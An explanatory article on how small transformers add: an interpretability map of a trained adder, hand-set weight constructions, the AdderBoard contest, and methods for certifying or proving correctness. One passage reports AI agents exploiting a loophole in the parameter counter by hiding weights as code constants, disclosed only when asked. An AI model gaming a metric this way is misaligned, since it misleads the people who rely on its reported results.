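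Their next, more elegant idea was for the model to store the whole sum of each pair of digits, a number from 0 to 18, and add the carries from the right. For 12345+67890, the pair sums are 7, 9, 11, 13 and 5. With the carries included, they become 8, 10, 12, 13 and 5, and their last digits are 8, 0, 2, 3 and 5. The answer's leading digit is 0 because the 8 is below 10. All six answer digits would then be ready at the equals sign, and the model would only have to write them out.

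Experiments ruled this out by showing that the model still computes SA afresh at each later position, one answer digit at a time. The researchers offer two reasons. The first is that the digit-by-digit method appears early in training and already works for simple questions, so once the loss is low, nothing pushes the model to replace it. The second is that the model has to predict only the first answer digit at the equals sign, so training does not reward having the others ready.

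The account behind the map held up because the researchers based it on what the model does. When they disabled nodes one at a time, they found that A5 depends on five heads and five MLP layers, and the account describes a way to compute A5 within that limit. It also matches which answer digits each node affects. For example, H1 at D′0 affects A5 to A2 but not A1 or A0. Where the account requires a state with three possible values, the outputs of most of the heads involved form three clusters.

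Because the researchers revised the account to match these results, the match supports it less strongly than a successful prediction would. They also had no comparable way to examine the MLP layers' outputs, so when a calculation needs both a head and an MLP layer, the map attributes it to the pair.

At two positions, D′0 and A2, the output of H1 forms two clusters instead of three. Quirke and colleagues leave this detail open and note that small changes to their pseudocode would accommodate either number. At both positions, though, H1 reads the units pair, which has only two states.

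## Setting the weights by hand

Anyone who knows an algorithm for addition can calculate a transformer's weights instead of training them. The designer knows from the start what every weight is for, whereas Quirke and colleagues had to work out their model's algorithm from experiments.

According to Papailiopoulos, an adder must pair the digits in each column, add each pair, and pass the carry to the next column. Attention pairs the digits and the MLP layer adds them. To handle the carry, a model can use the digits it has already written.

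Pairing digits is impossible without information about their positions. The questions 12+34= and 13+24= contain the same tokens in a different order, and their answers, 46 and 37, share no digits. In *Position Coupling*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) proved that a one-layer transformer with no positional information must begin both answers with the same digit. They calculated that such a model could correctly answer at most 6.2% of three-digit sums and 0.13% of five-digit sums.

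### A complete construction

Cho and colleagues also worked out all the weights of a one-layer transformer that adds. The model described here keeps their two attention heads and their rule for the carry, but chooses the output digit more simply. It reads the question in the usual order and writes the answer from the units upwards, so 57+68= should produce 5, then 2, then 1. A start marker comes before the first digit.

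Every token gets a label for its column. The units digits 7 and 8 have label 1, the tens digits 5 and 6 have label 2, and the plus and equals signs have label 0. Answer digits get the label of their own column, so the 5 that the model writes first has label 1. Cho and colleagues call this position coupling because tokens in different places share a label.

A token's vector holds its digit value (0 for the signs and the start marker), a constant 1, and codes for its own label and the next label up. Each code is a list of P entries, each 1 or −1. The dot product of a code with itself is P, and with any other code it is at most P − 2. A head whose query contains one code therefore gives its highest scores to the tokens whose keys contain the same code. Multiplying the scores by a large enough number M widens the gap so that the matching tokens receive almost all the attention. The start marker's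 key is set so that its score always ties with that of the best match.

The pair head fetches the two digits of the column that the model is about to write. At the equals sign, which has label 0, it attends equally to the start marker and the two tokens with label 1, which are 7 and 8. The marker's digit value is 0, so the average is 5, and a value weight of 3 turns this into 15, the sum of the pair. The marker is included for the last step, when no digits are left to fetch and it gets all the attention.

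The other head, the carry head, attends to tokens with the same label as the current one. When the model has just written the units digit 5, these are 7, 8 and the 5 itself. These three tokens and the start marker each get a quarter of the attention, so a value weight of 4 gives 7+8+5 = 20. The current token's digit is also in the residual stream, so the MLP layer can subtract it twice, which leaves 7+8−5 = 10.

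Let S be the sum of the current pair, s the digit just written, and t the previous pair's sum minus s. Suppose the previous column held the digits a and b and received a carry r, which is 0 or 1. Then a + b + r is s if that column did not carry and s + 10 if it did. Since t = a + b − s, t is −r in the first case and 10 − r in the second. So t is −1 or 0 if the column did not carry and 9 or 10 if it did, and the carry into the current column is 1 exactly when t is at least 9.

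The MLP layer turns t into a carry with two units of a type called ReLU, where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise:

carry = ReLU(t − 4) − ReLU(t − 5)

This is 0 when t is 4 or less and 1 when t is 5 or more. Since t should never lie between 0 and 9, a small error in the attention shares doesn't change the result.

A second threshold decides whether to subtract 10. It needs to know whether S plus the carry reaches 10, but units in the same layer cannot read each other's results. Cho and colleagues get round this by using t/10, which is −0.1 or 0 without a carry and 0.9 or 1 with one. So v = S + t/10 is either the column's true total or 0.1 below it, and two more ReLU units can test it:

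overflow = 2 ReLU(v − 9.2) − 2 ReLU(v − 9.7)

The overflow is 0 for totals up to 9 and 1 for totals of 10 or more. The MLP layer adds the carry to S and subtracts ten times the overflow, which gives the digit to write:

x = S + carry − 10 × overflow

The model still has to convert the number x into a score for each of the ten digit tokens. It gives digit k the score

2kx − k²

This equals x² − (x − k)². The x² is the same for every k, so the k closest to x gets the highest score. Each score is x times the fixed weight 2k, minus the constant k², so a single output matrix can compute all ten. Several entries on AdderBoard, Papailiopoulos's ranking of small adders, list a "parabolic" output head, a name that fits this formula. Cho and colleagues instead give each of the ten digits eight ReLU units that respond only when x is close to that digit. Two more units detect the end of the answer, so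 their MLP layer has 82 units, compared with four here.

### Adding 57 and 68

The table follows the model through the three digits of the answer.

| | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | = | 5 | 2 |
| S, from the pair head | 7+8 = 15 | 5+6 = 11 | 0 |
| Carry head's output | 0 | 7+8+5 = 20 | 5+6+2 = 13 |
| t, after subtracting 2s | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Carry | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| v | 15 | 12 | 0.9 |
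| Overflow | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Scores of x−1, x and x+1 | 24, 25, 24 | 3, 4, 3 | 0, 1, 0 |

At the equals sign, the carry head finds only tokens with a digit value of 0, so there is no carry into the units. The model writes 5, 2 and 1, which is 125 read backwards.

Each group of weights has its own job:

| Job | Weights |
|---|---|
| Pairing the digits | The label codes, and the query and key matrices of both heads |
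| Adding each pair | The digit values in the embedding, and the pair head's value weight of 3 |
| Passing the carry | The carry head's value weight of 4, and the first two ReLU units |
| Writing the digit | The last two ReLU units, and the output weights 2k and −k² |

The carry head matters most when a pair sums to 9. In Cho and colleagues' example, 653+49 = 702, the tens digits 5 and 4 sum to 9, so their carry state is uncertain. When the model computes the hundreds digit, it has already written the tens digit, 0, so t is 9 and the column carried. A model that writes the highest digit first doesn't have the tens digit yet, so it must resolve uncertain carry states in advance.

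This transformer uses the text of its answer, rather than a stored carry, to pass information from one step to the next. A recurrent network passes a state between steps instead. Liu points out in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* that such a network could probably add with fewer than ten parameters, using one neuron for the current digit and one for the carry.

Attention shares are never exactly zero, so tokens that do not match also contribute a little. Cho and colleagues proved that an M of at least ½ ln N + 3, where N is the number of tokens, keeps the error in each head's output below 0.1. For the ten tokens in this example, that is about 4.15. M grows slowly with N, so long numbers need only a slightly larger M. The number of available labels limits length more, since P entries can distinguish only 2^P labels. In Cho and colleagues' version, a model whose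 vectors have d entries can add numbers of up to 2^⌊(d−17)/2⌋ − 2 digits, which is 126 digits when d is 31.

To compare the construction with what training produces, they also gave the labels to a one-layer model with two heads and trained it on sums of up to five digits. One head came to attend to the two digits of the current pair, and the other to the previous pair and the digit just written, much as in the hand-set model. One-layer models with four heads, trained on numbers of up to 30 digits, added 200-digit numbers with a median accuracy above 95%. Training can therefore produce roughly this method, though the researchers had already done much of the pairing by choosing the labels.

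A similar construction would subtract, as long as the answer is not negative. In that case, t would be a − b − s, which is 0 or 1 if the previous column did not borrow and −10 or −9 if it did. In 325−129 the model writes 6 for the units, so t is 5−9−6 = −10 and 1 must be subtracted from the tens column. The pair head adds both digits with the same weight, so subtraction would need a separate head for each number. Negative answers are harder, because the model would have to determine which number is larger before it wrote the units digit. None of the hand-set models in this section subtracts, and AdderBoard requires only addition.

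### Adding with powers of ten

An attention head can also compute the carry without using the previous answer digit. A column receives a carry exactly when the parts of the two numbers to its right add up to at least 10^k, where k is the number of columns to its right. The head can test this by multiplying the digit sum of the nearest of those columns by 1/10, the next by 1/100 and so on, since there is a carry if the total is at least 1. For the hundreds column of 57+68, the total is 11/10 + 15/100 = 1.25, so there is a carry.

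ALiBi (attention with linear biases) can produce such weights by lowering each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. The shares depend on the exponential of the score, so lowering the score by ln 10, about 2.3, for each additional token of distance divides the share by ten each time. One AdderBoard entry with 33 parameters lists an ALiBi "prefix sum for carry".

The best-documented design of this family is a 36-parameter model, which AdderBoard lists under the name alexlitz. Its designer explains it in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, and the comments in its code, *TinyAdder*, outline its two layers. It writes the highest digit first, yet it never has to work out where a chain of carries ends, because it adds up the two whole numbers:

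1. In the first layer, a head attends to the start marker, the plus sign and the equals sign. Its attention to each of these falls tenfold with every step away from it, so each digit receives its own power of ten, with the largest for the highest digit. The numbers have a fixed length, so the marks are always 11 positions apart and the scale starts afresh after each one.
2. The first MLP layer is of a type called ReGLU, which can multiply two quantities together, so it can scale each digit by its power of ten.
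3. In the second layer, a single head gives every token equal attention, which yields the average of all the scaled digits. Digits already written in the answer count as negative, so the average represents what is still left to write.
4. The second MLP layer compares this remainder with all ten possible next digits, and the model writes the one that fits best.

In a three-digit example, 057+068 is 125. The best fit for the hundreds is the digit k for which (k + 0.5) × 100 is closest to 125. For 0, 1 and 2 the distances are 75, 25 and 125, so the model writes 1 and has 25 left. For the tens, 2 fits exactly, because 2.5 × 10 is 25, and that leaves 5. For the units, 4 and 5 fit equally well, because 4.5 and 5.5 are equally far from 5. The designer notes that the last digit therefore has to be rounded up.

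Two features of ordinary attention get in the way. A head computes an average, but the model needs a sum, and the two differ by a factor that depends on the number of tokens. The designer has another head compute that factor and shrinks the possible digits to match. The shares of an ordinary head also have to add up to 1, which spoils the exact tenfold decay. The designer therefore uses a variant called softmax1, which adds 1 to the denominator:

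share of position i = exp(x_i) / (1 + Σ_j exp(x_j))

Here x_i is the score of position i. With all the scores around −30 or lower, the exponentials are tiny, so the denominator is almost exactly 1 and each share is very nearly exp(x_i).

This approach requires high numerical precision. For example, when a head tests for a carry out of ten columns and the lower parts of the numbers add up to 9,999,999,999, its weighted sum is 0.9999999999 and there is no carry. If they add up to one more, the weighted sum is 1 and there is a carry. Single precision, which stores a number in 32 bits, rounds both sums to 1 because its values just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart. Double precision uses 64 bits and has a spacing of about 10⁻¹⁶ there, which is fine enough to distinguish the two sums. The 36-parameter model has the same problem, because it holds a total of up to 11 digits in one number and single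 precision keeps only about seven.

Even double precision fails for numbers longer than about 15 digits. The units-first construction has no such limit because neither of its heads outputs more than 27, the largest possible sum of three digits.

*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) also uses powers of ten, but puts them in the position vectors. Its construction is less complete than that of Cho and colleagues, who specify every weight. It relies on the universal approximation theorem for the step from a column total to an output digit. The theorem guarantees that a large enough MLP can approximate any continuous function, but it does not supply the weights.

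### Compiling programs into weights

Software can also calculate the weights. In 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do. One operation compares all pairs of positions and selects those that meet a condition, as an attention head does, and another averages the values at the selected positions. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, translates RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer. They built it so that researchers could test interpretability methods on a network whose algorithm they already know. Cho and colleagues borrowed a technique from this work, in which each step of the construction writes its result into entries of the residual stream that were left empty for it.

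*ALTA* (2024) presents a more recent compiler and uses it for addition. The program keeps a pointer to the current digit of each number, adds one pair of digits at a time, and stores the carry in a variable. The compiled transformer has six attention heads and an MLP layer at least 884 units wide, with one unit for each rule in the program. With a compiler, the designer doesn't have to do the algebra, but the resulting transformer is much larger than those people build by hand when they look for shortcuts.

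### The AdderBoard contest

Papailiopoulos started AdderBoard after asking two AI coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to each train the smallest transformer that could add two ten-digit numbers. Claude Code's model had 6,080 parameters and Codex's had 1,644. Other people then joined in with hand-coded and trained models.

An entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. The checking program also runs ten edge cases, such as very long carries. The model needs at least one self-attention layer and has to write its answer one token at a time. The code around it must not help with the addition, for instance by pairing the digits or keeping track of the carry. As a test, Papailiopoulos suggests that the same code should work for a different task if someone swaps in different weights.

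Under the rules, a number that the network uses in several places counts as one parameter, so entrants reuse weights wherever they can. For example, if the embedding of digit k is the pair (k, k²), the same table can produce the parabolic scores, because the dot product of (k, k²) and (2x, −1) is 2kx − k². An entry with 20 parameters lists a "quadratic tied embedding" that fits this description.

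Fixed formulas for token positions do not count toward the parameter total. In a common format, the first number has ten digits and a separator follows it, so matching digits of the two numbers are 11 tokens apart. Several entries use a sinusoidal position code that repeats every 11 tokens, which gives matching digits the same code. Pairing the digits then adds almost no parameters to the total, even though somebody had to choose the number 11.

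The size of a hand-set model therefore depends heavily on the counting rules. The designer of the 36-parameter model counts 95 parameters if every non-zero weight is included, and 36 if weights that only copy a value are excluded. With some changes to the design and the embedding excluded, the count drops to about 12. There is also a 9-parameter version of the code, described in its comments as pushing the rules. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* sets stricter rules for a second contest, counting frozen parameters as well as trained ones, along with most stored tables of constants.

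These are the smallest models of each kind on the April 2026 board, together with smaller ones reported elsewhere:

| Model | Weights | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| lokimorty, AdderBoard | Hand-set | 10 | 100% |
| Ganesan's AI agent, October 2026 | Hand-set | 5 | 100% |
| tbukic, AdderBoard | Trained | 62 | 100% |
| Zarechnev, March 2026 | Trained | 57 | 100% |

For the five-parameter model, Ganesan (2026) gave the task to an automated research system, as described in *Infinity Machine*. An AI agent designed the model from the rules alone in eight minutes, for $1.05. The model has one attention layer with two heads, uses a position code that repeats every 11 tokens, and gets the carry from the digits it has already written. It answered all 10,010 test questions correctly. Ganesan gives the previous record as 10 parameters under strict counting, or 6 under a disputed count.

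In the next session, Ganesan's agents got the count down to one parameter within two and a half minutes by turning four of the weights into constants in the program code, which the counter did not include. The agents disclosed the loophole when asked about risks for a reviewer, and strict counting brought the total back to five. With so few parameters, a record can depend as much on the counting rule as on what transformers can do.

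Perfect scores also apply only to the format the designer planned for. Arch222's *Handwritten Strict Transformer Adder* reports a 22-parameter model that made no errors in 100,000 ten-digit sums, but the model's weights do not support longer numbers.

### What training finds

Zarechnev (2026) made the 57-parameter model in *MicroAdder* by shrinking a 242-parameter design in twelve steps, retraining it each time and looking for weights that had become similar or stopped mattering. In the final version, a single matrix of ten weights serves three purposes. Training takes about five minutes on one graphics processor.

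Zarechnev calls the difference in size between hand-set and trained models the discoverability gap. When he wrote, the smallest hand-set models he knew of had 36 to 40 parameters. His own trained model was only 1.43 times as large as the 40-parameter one, and he expected the gap to keep closing. Hand-set models have since shrunk faster than trained ones, and his model is now 5.7 times as large as the ten-parameter entry on AdderBoard and more than 11 times as large as Ganesan's.

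A hand-set model shows only that suitable weights exist, and the trained record of 57 parameters does not show that training needs that many. The hand-set and trained records are just the smallest sizes anyone has reached. Early on, several entrants saw the accuracy of trained models collapse below about 800 parameters, and Papailiopoulos still lists this "parameter cliff" among the findings. Trained models with less than a tenth as many parameters now score 100%, so the cliff reflected the designs and training methods of the time.

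Better evidence comes from changing the training while keeping the model nearly the same. At 75 parameters, only about one in ten of Zarechnev's training runs learned to add. He then raised the share of carry-heavy examples from 0.3 to 0.8 and phased them out on a fixed schedule instead of in response to the model's accuracy. At 74 parameters, all three runs succeeded, which is a small sample but a large improvement. Suitable weights must have existed already, but the earlier training did not reliably reach them.

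Ordinary training probably cannot find some hand-set solutions. The designer of the 36-parameter model doubts that a transformer could feasibly learn it, because its very large output scores would make training unstable and hardly anyone trains in double precision. He thinks training might still find something analogous. Cho and colleagues' attention patterns suggest that the units-first method is easier to learn. Zarechnev also reports that the 57-parameter model passes carries through the digits it has written. The construction above shows that a single-layer model can do this, although his introduction says it cannot.

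The two categories are less distinct than the ranking suggests. Zarechnev's model learned all 57 of its counted parameters from random starting values, but he fixed its digit-position codes by formula and took the idea of rotating the queries relative to the keys from a hand-coded model with 40 parameters.

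## Checking that the circuit is correct

Copying the addition model makes sense only if the model deserves trust, so Quirke and colleagues set a standard for it. In the 2024 version of their paper, they call a model "known-good" if it meets three conditions:

1. Researchers understand the model's algorithm and the circuits that carry it out.
2. They have identified and tested every edge case of the task.
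3. The model makes at most one mistake in a million predictions.

The paper defines "verified" in a footnote to mean that a group of connected neurons "reliably and causally contributes to the model's output in a meaningful, understandable way", with empirical evidence for this. This is a weaker standard than a mathematician might expect, since a verified circuit could still give a wrong answer to a question that nobody tried.

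Addition suits the second condition well because the arithmetic determines the edge cases. The units pair has two possible carry states and every other pair has three, so a five-digit question has one of 2 × 3⁴ = 162 patterns of states, and a ten-digit question has one of 39,366. Testing every pattern is easy, but a single pattern can cover many questions. For example, 450,000 five-digit questions share the pattern in which a carry runs from the units to the front of the answer. A few dozen tests of that pattern tell us about the rest only if the model treats all pairs in the same state alike. That depends on the model's internals, so the second condition depends on the first.

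### What a million questions can show

Suppose a model answers a million random questions without a mistake. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − p)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−1,000,000 p)

At 3.69 failures per million, this chance is 2.5%, so that rate is the upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval. Quirke and colleagues report this limit in the current version of their paper. There are ten billion five-digit questions, so a model that failed at this rate would get about 36,900 of them wrong.

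The pass mark is also lenient. A model with a true failure rate of three per million has about a 20% chance of making at most one mistake in a million questions. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to one per million, the model must answer about 3.7 million questions without a mistake.

Testing with random questions can miss rare errors. A million random five-digit sums include about 45 in which a carry passes from the units through every other digit, so a model that got all such sums wrong would almost certainly fail the test. With ten digits, only 0.45 in a billion random sums have such a carry, and a million random questions have about a 1 in 2,200 chance of including even one. A model could therefore get all 45 billion of these ten-digit sums wrong and still pass the test.

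A table in the 2024 paper makes these cascades look far more common than they are. It sorts questions by how far a carry travels and gives the hardest class a frequency of about 2% for five digits and 3 × 10⁻⁴ for ten. Those figures match 0.45⁵ and 0.45¹⁰, the chance that every pair of digits produces a carry by itself, as in 66666+77777. No carry in that sum has to pass through a pair that adds up to 9, so the sum doesn't test a cascade. For ten digits, the true frequency is about 750,000 times lower than the table's figure.

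The paper does not specify whether the million test questions were random or enriched with cascades. They were probably random, or nearly so, because the one-layer model failed about as often as its algorithm should on random questions. A test set full of cascades would have caused many more failures. The researchers also wrote validation questions by hand to cover the edge cases, and kept these out of the training data. For long numbers, the evidence from testing that the models handle full-length cascades must come mainly from these handwritten questions.

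### How many examples would be enough?

*Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) analyzes how much a tester can gain by choosing the test examples carefully. It starts from a class of candidate functions, such as all those that networks of a certain size can compute. A set of examples certifies the correct function if every other function in the class gets at least one of the examples wrong.

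Their sharpest theorem concerns networks of threshold gates, which computer scientists also call circuits. A threshold gate adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total reaches a set value, and 0 otherwise. Take any function of n bits that such a network can compute with s gates and a depth of at least two. If the class of candidates includes networks with one more gate, certifying the function takes all 2ⁿ possible inputs. The proof builds a large family of networks that are almost right:

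1. Choose t of the n input bits and sort the inputs into 2ᵗ blocks, according to the values of those bits.
2. For each block, add one gate that outputs 1 only for inputs in that block. The gate adds the chosen bits that should be 1, subtracts those that should be 0, and checks whether the total equals the number that should be 1.
3. Connect this gate to the output with a weight that outweighs everything else. Inside the block it forces a fixed answer, picked to be wrong for at least half of the inputs there. Outside the block it changes nothing.
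4. The blocks do not overlap, so one example can expose at most one of these "deceivers". Exposing them all takes at least 2ᵗ examples, and t can be as large as n.

Allowing one extra gate can greatly increase the number of examples needed. One function in the paper outputs 1 if exactly one of its n input bits is 1 or if all of them are. If the network is known to have at most two gates, n(n−1)/2 + 2n + 2 examples are enough to verify that it computes this function, which is 232 examples for 20 bits. If the network may have three gates, a tester has to check all 1,048,576 inputs.

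For transformers, one extra attention head in the last layer and six extra entries in the residual stream have a similar effect. The theorem assumes hard attention, in which a head divides its attention equally among the positions with the highest score. The added head gives a score of 2 to each chosen position whose bit differs from the block's pattern, 1 to each chosen position that matches, and 0 to the rest. The head therefore attends only to mismatches if there are any, and outputs 0. If every chosen bit matches, it outputs 1, which the model uses to override its answer.

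Tolerating a fixed share of errors makes the circuit much easier to certify, because a well-chosen set of examples can then be fairly small. But even one error per million would mean 100 trillion wrong answers across all 10²⁰ ten-digit questions.

The theorem allows for the worst network in the class, and training might never produce anything like a deceiver. To see what training does produce, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained small transformers to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers was correct. During training, the models also received the correct sum bits and carries. Each model had to pass two checks without a single error, one on training data and one on validation data. The checks used up to 20,000 pairs of numbers each, and every pair came with its correct sum and all the versions of that sum with one bit changed. The researchers then tested 150 models at each length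 on the quarter of all number pairs that they had held back:

| | 8 bits | 10 bits | 12 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back examples | 163,840 | 3,145,728 | 58,720,256 |
| Models with errors, out of 150 | 1 | 10 | 44 |
| Median errors per flawed model | 2 | 5 | 15.5 |
| Most errors by one model | 2 | 29 | 292 |

The median of 15.5 errors at 12 bits is about 0.26 per million examples, so a typical flawed model would easily meet the six-nines standard. The flawed models tended to fail on different inputs. At 10 bits, no two of the ten shared an error, and at 12 bits, the 44 included a group of 40 in which no two shared an error.

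Someone who knew where the errors were could expose all ten flawed 10-bit models with ten examples. Random sampling would need 3,010,601 examples, 96% of the test set, for a 95% chance of catching them all. The researchers also tried a smaller set that concentrated on the three highest bits of the sum. It contained 80% of the error locations at 12 bits, but one flawed model made no errors in it.

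These models classify sums as correct or incorrect instead of producing them, so their error rates do not carry over to the decimal adders. Their pattern of errors still suggests that a trained adder can pass a long test and yet get a few other sums wrong, and that one model's mistakes are a poor predictor of those of another model trained the same way.

### Evidence from inside the addition model

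The checks so far test the model as a black box. Quirke and colleagues also look inside it for evidence, though each of their methods supports a different claim.

They ablated a node by replacing its output with its average over a batch of questions, then recorded which answers went wrong. They also grouped the questions by difficulty to separate the nodes used in every sum from those that matter only when carries occur. Ablation shows that the model depends on a node, but not what the node computes.

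Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a node's output varies most, so researchers can plot the outputs for many questions on a two-dimensional chart. In the five-digit model, nine combinations of a node and an answer digit produced clusters that matched the carry states of a digit pair. The outputs of these nodes therefore contain the carry state, but the chart cannot show whether later parts of the model use it.

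Activation patching tests whether the model uses a component's output as the map describes. According to the map of the five-digit model, head H1 and the MLP layer at D′2 work out whether the hundreds pair carries, and the model needs this for A5 and A4. An experimenter could record their outputs on 12345+67890, where the hundreds pair is 3+8 and carries, and put them into a run on 12045+67890 = 079935, where the pair is 0+8 and does not carry. If the map is right, the model should act as if a carry had entered the thousands column. The thousands pair, 2+7, sums to 9 and would pass the carry on, so A4 should change from 7 to 8. A5 should stay 0, because the ten-thousands pair sums to 7 and would not carry. A3 should stay 9, because the model gets the carry for that digit from the raw digits.

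Quirke and colleagues ran patching experiments of this kind on the heads in their map and reported that all the results were consistent with it. The findings closely match the claims for the simpler sub-tasks. For example, the heads that should compute SA_2 do add the two hundreds digits, and patching them affects A2.

The experimental results match the map less closely for the nodes that should combine several columns. The map assigns H1 at the equals sign to SV_3, the carry out of the thousands column after accounting for all the lower digits. The experiment showed that this head depends on the two thousands digits, responds to a carry there and affects A5. ST_3 alone would produce the same result, so it remains unclear whether the states of the thousands pair and the lower pairs are combined as TriAdd describes. The same is true of H1 at D′0, where the map shows the tens state combined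 with the units pair but the patching result covers only the units.

In the current version of the paper, the researchers say that earlier work had not causally confirmed the multi-digit carry. This undercuts part of the 2024 claim. The combining step lets a two-layer model handle cascades that a one-layer model cannot, and the 2024 evidence for it was clusters, ablations and high accuracy. The test results still stand. But the first condition for "known-good" is that researchers understand the circuits, and they had not directly tested their plausible account of the most important step.

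Path patching, which the current version adds to the methods, suits this kind of question because it changes only what one node passes to another chosen node, without altering the first node's other effects. For example, an experimenter could change the hundreds state only along the path from D′2 to the equals sign. If the model follows TriAdd, the first answer digit should then change exactly when the thousands and ten-thousands pairs both sum to 9.

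The researchers also tested whether the nodes they identified are enough by themselves. They kept 48 of a model's 152 nodes and replaced the outputs of the other 104 with averages, and the model retained 0.94 of its addition accuracy. In a harsher version, they replaced each disabled node's output with its output from another question, which can push the model toward a wrong answer as well as remove information. The retained accuracy fell to 0.62. Random sets of nodes retained none of the accuracy. The 48 nodes clearly account for most of the model's addition accuracy, but a 6% loss is large compared with a standard of one error per million, so the full model's reliability depends partly on the other nodes.

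The researchers also looked for the algorithm in other models. They described how to recognize a node that performs each sub-task: which digits it attends to, which answer digit it affects, which questions need it, how its outputs cluster, and what ablating it does. Software then searched each model for nodes that fit. In 2024 it found the full set of sub-tasks in seven two-layer addition models, and the researchers declared all seven known-good. The current version reports the same basic structure in 27 accurate models, including mixed ones. This agreement makes it unlikely that the algorithm is an accident of one training run. But the search can only find the sub-tasks the researchers described, so it would miss any other mechanism the models share.

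### Proving a hand-set design by cases

A designer who sets the weights by hand can replace much of this evidence with a proof. A perfect score on the 10,000 random sums in the contest Papailiopoulos runs is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 369 per million, so a stronger guarantee has to come from the design.

Consider the one-layer model built from Cho and colleagues' two attention heads, which writes its answer from the units upwards. Within a column, only three things can vary: the two digits, a and b, and the carry r that arrives from the right. That makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. For each of them, the proof must establish that:

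- the model writes the right digit, (a + b + r) mod 10
- its carry test then gives the right carry for the next column.

The carry test uses t, the sum of the previous pair of digits minus the digit just written. For example, if the digits are 5 and 4 and there is no incoming carry, the model writes 9, so t is 0 and the next column receives no carry. The other 199 cases need the same two checks.

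Induction extends the result from single columns to entire numbers. No carry enters the units column, and the carry head correctly outputs 0 there. The 200 checks show that whenever the carry into a column is right, the digit in that column and the carry into the next are also right. So every digit is right, for numbers of any length that the model's column labels can handle. For ten-digit numbers, this replaces 10²⁰ test questions with 200 short checks.

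The argument so far assumes that each head attends only to the tokens it should. To allow for leakage to other tokens, the proof can use Cho and colleagues' bound, which keeps the error in each head's output below 0.1. That error has to pass through each step of the MLP layer:

- **Carry.** The thresholds for t are far from any value it should take, so an error of 0.1 cannot change the carry.
- **Overflow.** The model decides whether to subtract 10 from v = S + t/10, where S is the sum of the current pair. Errors of 0.1 in S and in t move v by at most 0.11. Without leakage, v is at most 9 or at least 9.9, and the thresholds are at 9.2 and 9.7, so there is room for an error of 0.2 on either side.
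- **Digit.** The number x that the model converts into a digit is off by less than 0.1. The output step picks the nearest digit, which works for any error below 0.5.

Rounding error also needs a bound, because a computer stores most fractions only approximately. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) gives two rules for this and applies them to small networks whose weights a language model wrote from a plain-language specification. The first rule covers weights and inputs that are whole multiples of a power of two, such as 1/8. If the absolute values of the terms each unit sums add up to no more than 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) times that power of two, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic makes no rounding error, whatever order the computer adds the terms in. Testing such a network on every possible input then amounts to a proof that it is correct.

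The adder's MLP layer uses weights such as 1/10, which are not of this form, so it needs the second rule. A sum of n terms has a rounding error of at most about n × 2⁻²⁴ times the total size of the terms, plus any error from the previous layer. For v, this is less than 0.0001. Leakage leaves a margin of 0.09, so rounding is harmless here. The networks in the paper are not transformers, and the rules do not cover the exponentials in attention, so a complete proof for the adder would also need a bound on the error in computing them.

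Bhattacharjee and colleagues used these rules and several proof methods to prove 12 of 15 networks correct on every input of a stated kind. Each proof took about a minute or less. The network closest to an adder checks the Luhn checksum, which catches typing errors in card numbers. There are 10¹⁶ possible 16-digit strings, but the digits affect the result only through a total with 145 possible values. A program checked those values instead of the strings and finished in a tenth of a second.

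Proofs of this kind also show where a network stops working. One proof established that a network for finding shortest paths is correct only for distances up to 4,096. The researchers predicted that on a path made of steps of length 5 it would first fail at step 820, where the distance is 4,100, and it did. Hand-set weights can also be wrong when the method behind them is right. A network that gives the day of the week for a date was wrong for every date until the researchers corrected one constant from 4 to 5.

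A proof also holds only for the arithmetic it assumes, and many language models run at less than 32-bit precision. Sah found that hand-set circuits in IBM's Granite model got 99.17% of six-digit problems right in a 16-bit format. When the arithmetic part ran in 32 bits, the score rose to 100%, which suggests rounding caused the failures.

### Guarantees for learned weights

A trained model has no design specification, so a proof about it has to start from what researchers have learned about its internals. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on a task even simpler than addition. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models each had one attention head and no MLP layer, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

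The models work by attending more to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. When a number rises by 1, the attention it receives grows about 3.4 times. The researchers used this explanation to write programs that take a model's weights and calculate an accuracy that the model is certain to reach:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
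| Check the model's parts separately | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
| Rely more heavily on the explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

Four numbers from 0 to 63 give only 16.8 million inputs, so running them all is feasible here, but each added number multiplies that total by 64. The second proof treats the attention, the copying and the direct path around the head separately. Since the order of the numbers hardly matters, it examines only sequences with at most three different numbers and uses them to bound the rest. This takes about four million times less computation than running every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

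Gross and colleagues compare their proof method to ablation. In an ordinary ablation, the experimenter replaces the unexplained part of a model with something neutral, such as its average, and measures how well the rest performs. For a proof, they have to assume that the unexplained part takes whatever value does the most damage. An explanation that omits something important therefore gives a weak guarantee, so the guarantee is a useful measure of the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations (2025)* recommends the method for this purpose and also cites later work on it by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

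Assuming the worst weakens a proof's guarantee when small unexplained effects pass through several parts of a model. If researchers do not know how the effects combine, the proof must allow for the most harmful combination, even if it never occurs. Two of the shorter proofs for these very small models guaranteed an accuracy of only about 0.0003%. The five-digit addition model has six heads and two MLP layers, and "known-good" requires 99.9999% accuracy. A compact proof of that accuracy would need a far more complete explanation of the model than the published map provides.

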